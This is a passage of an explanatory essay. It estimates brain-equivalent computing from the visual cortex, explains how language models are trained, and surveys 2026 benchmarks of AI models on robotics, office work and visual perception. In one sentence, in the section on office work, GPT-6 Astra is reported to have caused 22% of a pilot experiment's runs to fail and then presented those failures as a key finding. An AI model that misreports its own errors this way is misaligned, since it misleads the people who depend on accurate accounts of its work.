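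*B* = (10¹⁰ × 100) / (0.1 × 0.01) = 10¹⁵ operations per second

With *h* still at 100, the answer changes as follows:

| Fraction of the area's capacity that the task uses | If visual cortex has 10% of the brain's neurons | If it has 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| 1% | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ |
| 0.1% | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ |

If the network accounts for a smaller part of the brain, the rest appears to need more computing. Carlsmith also varies *h* from 10 to 1,000, and his full range runs from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He chose 100 because a network of about that size performed better on unfamiliar photographs. To get 1,000, he multiplied by a further ten, and he says he "pulled this number out of thin air".

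The choice of network matters just as much. The blog post *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* compares V1 with CoAtNet-7, a larger image classifier that uses 2.6 × 10¹² operations per picture. It gives V1 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons and treats the network as doing all of V1's work:

2.6 × 10¹² × 10 × (86 × 10⁹ / 280 × 10⁶) ≈ 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

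The same calculation with EfficientNet-B2 gives about 3 × 10¹², 2,600 times lower. If CoAtNet-7 covered only 1% of V1's work, the estimate would be 100 times higher, or 8 × 10¹⁷. The post's author then abandons the premise, because the visual system also handles movement, combines successive glances and receives a far more detailed image than the network does.

The fraction *f* is the weakest part of the calculation. Carlsmith considers estimating it from how well networks predict neurons. In one study of monkey V1, the image shown explained about 28% of the variance in roughly half of the neurons, and object-recognition networks could account for about half of that, which gives 7% (0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5). But a network can predict a neuron's activity without doing what the neuron does, so this figure is not a measure of how much of V1's work the network does. V1 also does work unrelated to recognizing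 objects. In mice, its activity reflects the animal's own movements and where the animal believes it is in a maze.

There may be no correct value of *f*. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Both help move a load, but a wheelbarrow does not do a definite percentage of what legs do. Similarly, a network that names objects may not do a definite percentage of what visual cortex does, in which case even a cautious guess such as "at least 1%" would have no clear meaning.

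Carlsmith therefore gives these estimates little weight. He relies more on a separate method, based on the number of synapses and how often they receive signals, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He treats the results from visual cortex as weak evidence that this range is not far too low. Overall, he judges that 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software.

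### What a correct estimate would leave open

Estimating the whole brain's computing needs from the visual system's share of neurons assumes that the rest of the brain needs about as much computing per neuron as the visual system does. This is a weaker assumption than cortical uniformity, since two quite different algorithms can use the same number of operations. For the same reason, a correct total would show how powerful a computer needs to be, but not whether the algorithm that works for vision also works in the rest of the brain.

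The total would also not be a minimum. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers with far fewer operations than a person's brain appears to use, and similar shortcuts might exist for other tasks. A machine might also need more operations than the estimate if its methods were less efficient than the brain's. A count of operations also leaves out memory and the speed at which a computer can move information between its parts, both of which matter.

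All these figures describe a system that has already learned, so they leave out training, which is a much larger omission. According to Carlsmith, ResNet-152, a standard image network, needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. The computation needed to train a system with general intelligence would depend on its learning algorithm, data and objective. The retina and visual cortex provide little information about any of these for planning or reasoning.

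Carlsmith lists a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performed about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Ten of them would have reached 10¹⁵, his central estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain, for about $100,000. The Fugaku supercomputer was already at 4 × 10¹⁷. If his estimate is right, many laboratories could already afford enough computing power to run a system as capable as the brain, but they did not know how to create one.

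## General AI systems that were not modelled on sensory cortex

The last step of the argument from sensory cortex is the prediction that the methods behind image networks, taken further, will lead to general intelligence. The opposite prediction is that deep networks will not get beyond perception. Engineers have since built models that write software, solve mathematical problems and operate computers. These models fit each prediction only in part.

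### How engineers train general-purpose models

Today's language models are transformers, and engineers train them in two main stages. In pretraining, the model receives an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict each piece from the pieces before it. It minimises

*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the piece at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, a piece given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a piece given 0.01 adds 4.6. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. The text includes arithmetic, computer code, arguments and stories, so a model has to learn something about all of these to predict it well.

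Multimodal models take in pictures, sound or video as well as text. The transformer usually processes patches of a picture alongside the words. Many models use a separately trained image network to prepare the patches, and this network is related to the ones that neuroscientists compare with visual cortex.

The other main stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program or another model scores them. In the simplest version, each weight then changes as follows:

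*w* ← *w* + *λ*(*R* − *b*) · ∂log *p*(*y*)/∂*w*

Here, *R* is the score of answer *y*, *b* is the average score on that problem, and *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model writes *y*. Suppose a model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so *R* − *b* is 0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, regardless of the steps that led to them.

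OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for one of the leading models of late 2026, credits research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to behave as people want). Neither the pretraining objective nor the reinforcement learning objective includes a measure of similarity to the brain. If a language model predicts activity in the brain's language areas, that is a by-product of its training.

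### What the models can and cannot do

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. It scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. It can also operate a computer through the screen, for example to fill in forms, analyse data or test software. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which measures this ability, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

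Language models can also control a simulated humanoid robot. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test from November in which the robot had 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, each model practised five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then made ten attempts in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

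The results varied greatly by task. GPT-6.2 Astra always managed to play a melody on a toy piano and to add a number on an abacus. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

These systems also still fall short at office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6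 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence. His definition covers only intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and even there he finds areas where the model falls well behind people. The robot and office tests show that these models still fall short of the broader standard, which is human-level ability across a range of tasks about as wide as a human's.

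### What this means for the two predictions

The prediction that deep networks would be limited to perception was wrong. Networks trained by gradient descent have learned to work out the rules of unfamiliar games and to solve research-level mathematics problems, both of which require general cognition. Image classifiers never learned to do mathematics, but the prediction was usually about deep networks in general, which include transformers.

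These abilities also did not require a close match to sensory cortex. Engineers did not select the models for such a match, and much of the training data was text rather than images or sound. In image recognition, where researchers have measured the match directly, Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate networks matched inferior temporal cortex no better than much less accurate ones.

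The success of these models therefore partly supports the conclusion of the four-step argument, but it gives little support to the reasoning. Gradient descent, many layers and more data did take networks far beyond vision. But engineers also replaced the architecture, the data and the objective, and they did not need comparisons with the brain to do so. The models' success is good evidence for training large networks on varied data, and that evidence does not depend on any comparison between networks and the brain.

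### Tests that separate seeing from reasoning

When a multimodal model gives a wrong answer about a picture, it may have misread the picture or reasoned badly about it. Several recent benchmarks are designed to separate these causes with questions that need little knowledge or reasoning.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 questions that test skills people develop in early childhood, such as spotting small differences and following a line through a tangle. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, which was also lower than six-year-olds scored. The same model had scored 92.8% on a well-known set of college-level questions with pictures. When asked which points were connected by tangled lines, adults were right 89.5% of the time and Gemini 13.2%.

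Other tests from early 2026 found similar weaknesses. *KidVis* (2026) compared 20 models with children aged six and seven on ten kinds of simple visual task, and reported that the models did substantially worse. *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) used problems from primary-school assessments in Zambia and India. Models scored from near chance to 78%, and had the most trouble with folding, reflection and rotation.

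Newer models have improved quickly on some of these skills. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) contains 2,876 questions, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol got 37.2% of them right and GPT-6 Astra 65.6%. On tracing lines, the scores were 28% and 84%. Counting remained very hard, and even GPT-6 Astra scored only 27.5%.

These figures count a question as solved if at least one of three attempts was right, which flatters the models. If a model's chance of success on a question is *p* and the attempts are independent, then

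chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)³

GPT-6 Astra's result of 65.6% means that it was right on somewhere between about 30% and 65.6% of single attempts. The figure would be about 30% if every question were equally hard, and 65.6% if the model always solved some questions and never solved the others. However, the scores understate models' general visual ability, because Su and colleagues had removed the questions that were already easy for models.

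Some of the errors suggest that a model's expectations override what is in the picture. In an analysis of failures, all four models read the misspelled word "cirto" in a cartoon speech bubble as "Grito", Spanish for "shout". When the outline of a panda was hidden among zigzag stripes, the models answered "cat", "tiger" or "fox". But Su and colleagues warn that a wrong answer can also come from misunderstanding the question, faulty reasoning or a mistake by the model that graded it.

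Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested something closer to everyday understanding. Their 522 questions are about what a picture or video implies, such as why a man stopped running after a bus. People scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. Without the pictures and videos, the model scored 6.6%, so it could not have guessed most of the answers from the wording. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows a photograph of a library shelf and asks whether two more books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but three leading models each answered no on all three attempts.

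Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause. They attributed 53% to errors in perception (such as misjudging size or the direction something faces), 41% to errors in inferring what the picture does not show, and 5% to faulty logic. Many people would also call the second category reasoning, since it includes working out a hidden cause or a person's motive. By that definition, reasoning errors account for almost half of the failures.

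Results from a test of video question answering support the emphasis on perception. *Perception First* (2026) reports that the hardest questions were about depth, viewpoint and counting, while questions about causes and social situations were nearly solved. More elaborate reasoning lowered the model's score. One prompt explaining how to judge depth lowered it by 5.8 percentage points because it overrode what the model had already perceived correctly. In the study by Guo and colleagues, however, social understanding was the weakest area for 21 of 25 models. The choice of questions therefore partly determines whether a model seems to lack perception or understanding.

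Small visual errors can also add up. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) found that models describing a picture often got individual facts right but failed when every essential fact had to be right. If a model is right about each of ten facts 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

Models don't trail people on every visual test. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model has to produce an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. Gemini 4 Carbon matched the human score, although both scores were well below perfect.

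| What the test requires | Source | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual skills | Chen and colleagues | 49.7% | 94.1% |
| Unstated facts in videos | *Perception First* | 81.2% | 83.0% |
| What a scene implies | Guo and colleagues | 53.6% | 93.1% |
| Visual questions that people find easy | Su and colleagues | 65.6% (best of three attempts) | Three people solved every question |
| Drawing a floor plan from photographs | Andon Labs | 0.586 out of 1 | 0.586 out of 1 |

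### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. This is called Moravec's paradox. He argued that people see and move well, without noticing the effort, because these abilities had been evolving for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is recent, and he thought it seems difficult mainly because people are not very good at it.

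*KidVis* presents its results as confirming the paradox. The robot test also fits the paradox, since the models that could do sums on an abacus could not put clothes into a washing machine.

Compared with people, today's models are therefore weaker at many visual tasks than at mathematics. But the history of deep learning only partly fits the paradox. Networks learned to name objects in photographs years before they could write a proof, and Su and colleagues had to search for pictures that models still get wrong. The tasks that remain hard are mostly counting, comparing, rotating and judging whether things fit. Many of these take more than a glance, and they resemble Ullman's visual routines more than core object recognition. Perception lags behind reasoning if it includes everything people do with their eyes, but not if it means only the object recognition that neuroscientists have mostly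 used to compare networks with the ventral stream.

Training data may explain the pattern better than evolution does. People have written down a vast number of proofs and programs, including the steps, but hardly anyone writes down how they count rings or fold a shirt. Photo captions usually mention the main objects but not their exact number or position. Computers can also check proofs and programs, which makes these tasks well suited to reinforcement learning. If training data is the reason, better data should narrow the gap, and the jump in line tracing shows that such a gap can shrink fast. However, Su and colleagues point out that only a training experiment could show whether more data would help.

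### The debt to neuroscience

Research on the senses still contributed to these models through the history of deep learning. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) traces neural networks to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as simple logic devices that either turn on or don't. They were trying to explain the nervous system rather than build a machine.

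Convolutional networks draw more on the study of vision in particular. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded to an edge in one place, and others that responded to the same edge across a range of positions. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network, the neocognitron, that alternated layers of units modelled on the two types of cell. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network by backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten digits. AlexNet was a much larger network of this kind, and its success in 2012 persuaded many engineers to take up deep learning. One of the essential parts of transformers, the residual connection, also came from later image networks. It adds a layer's input to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train.

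This history shows that ideas from visual neuroscience helped engineers find methods that work, but it gives much less support to the argument from brain alignment. The useful discoveries came from experiments on single cells half a century before AlexNet, while the 2014 comparisons with inferior temporal cortex came after AlexNet had succeeded. Vision may not have been the only route to such methods, since deep networks without convolution were improving speech recognition by 2012.

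### Sight and hearing in a definition of general intelligence

The weakness in vision matters more if perception is a large part of general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten equally weighted abilities, based on a theory that psychologists derived from a century of human test results. Two of the ten are visual processing and auditory processing. The definition leaves out motor skills and touch, so the laundry task would not count.

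| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

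GPT-4 scored 27 points, none of them for sight or hearing. A machine with perfect sight and hearing but no other ability would score 20.

Even those 20 points include more than perception. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), interpreting images and video makes up 40% of the visual score, and the rest is for generating images, visual reasoning and scanning a scene. Speech recognition makes up 40% of the auditory score. The two skills closest to what the sensory networks learned are therefore worth about 8 points out of 100. GPT-5 got half marks for interpreting images, full marks for speech recognition and no marks for visual reasoning.

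The equal weights were chosen rather than derived from evidence about minds. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) instead gives sight and hearing 8% each and reasoning 14%, though it describes these weights as only illustrative. With them, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to about 64.

Adding up the points also assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* calculates a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together so that one very low score pulls down the whole. On that measure, GPT-5's visual score falls from 40% to about 1%. The lower score is a better guide to how well GPT-5 would do a job that requires every visual skill, such as doing the laundry, but the 40% is better for jobs that require only a few.
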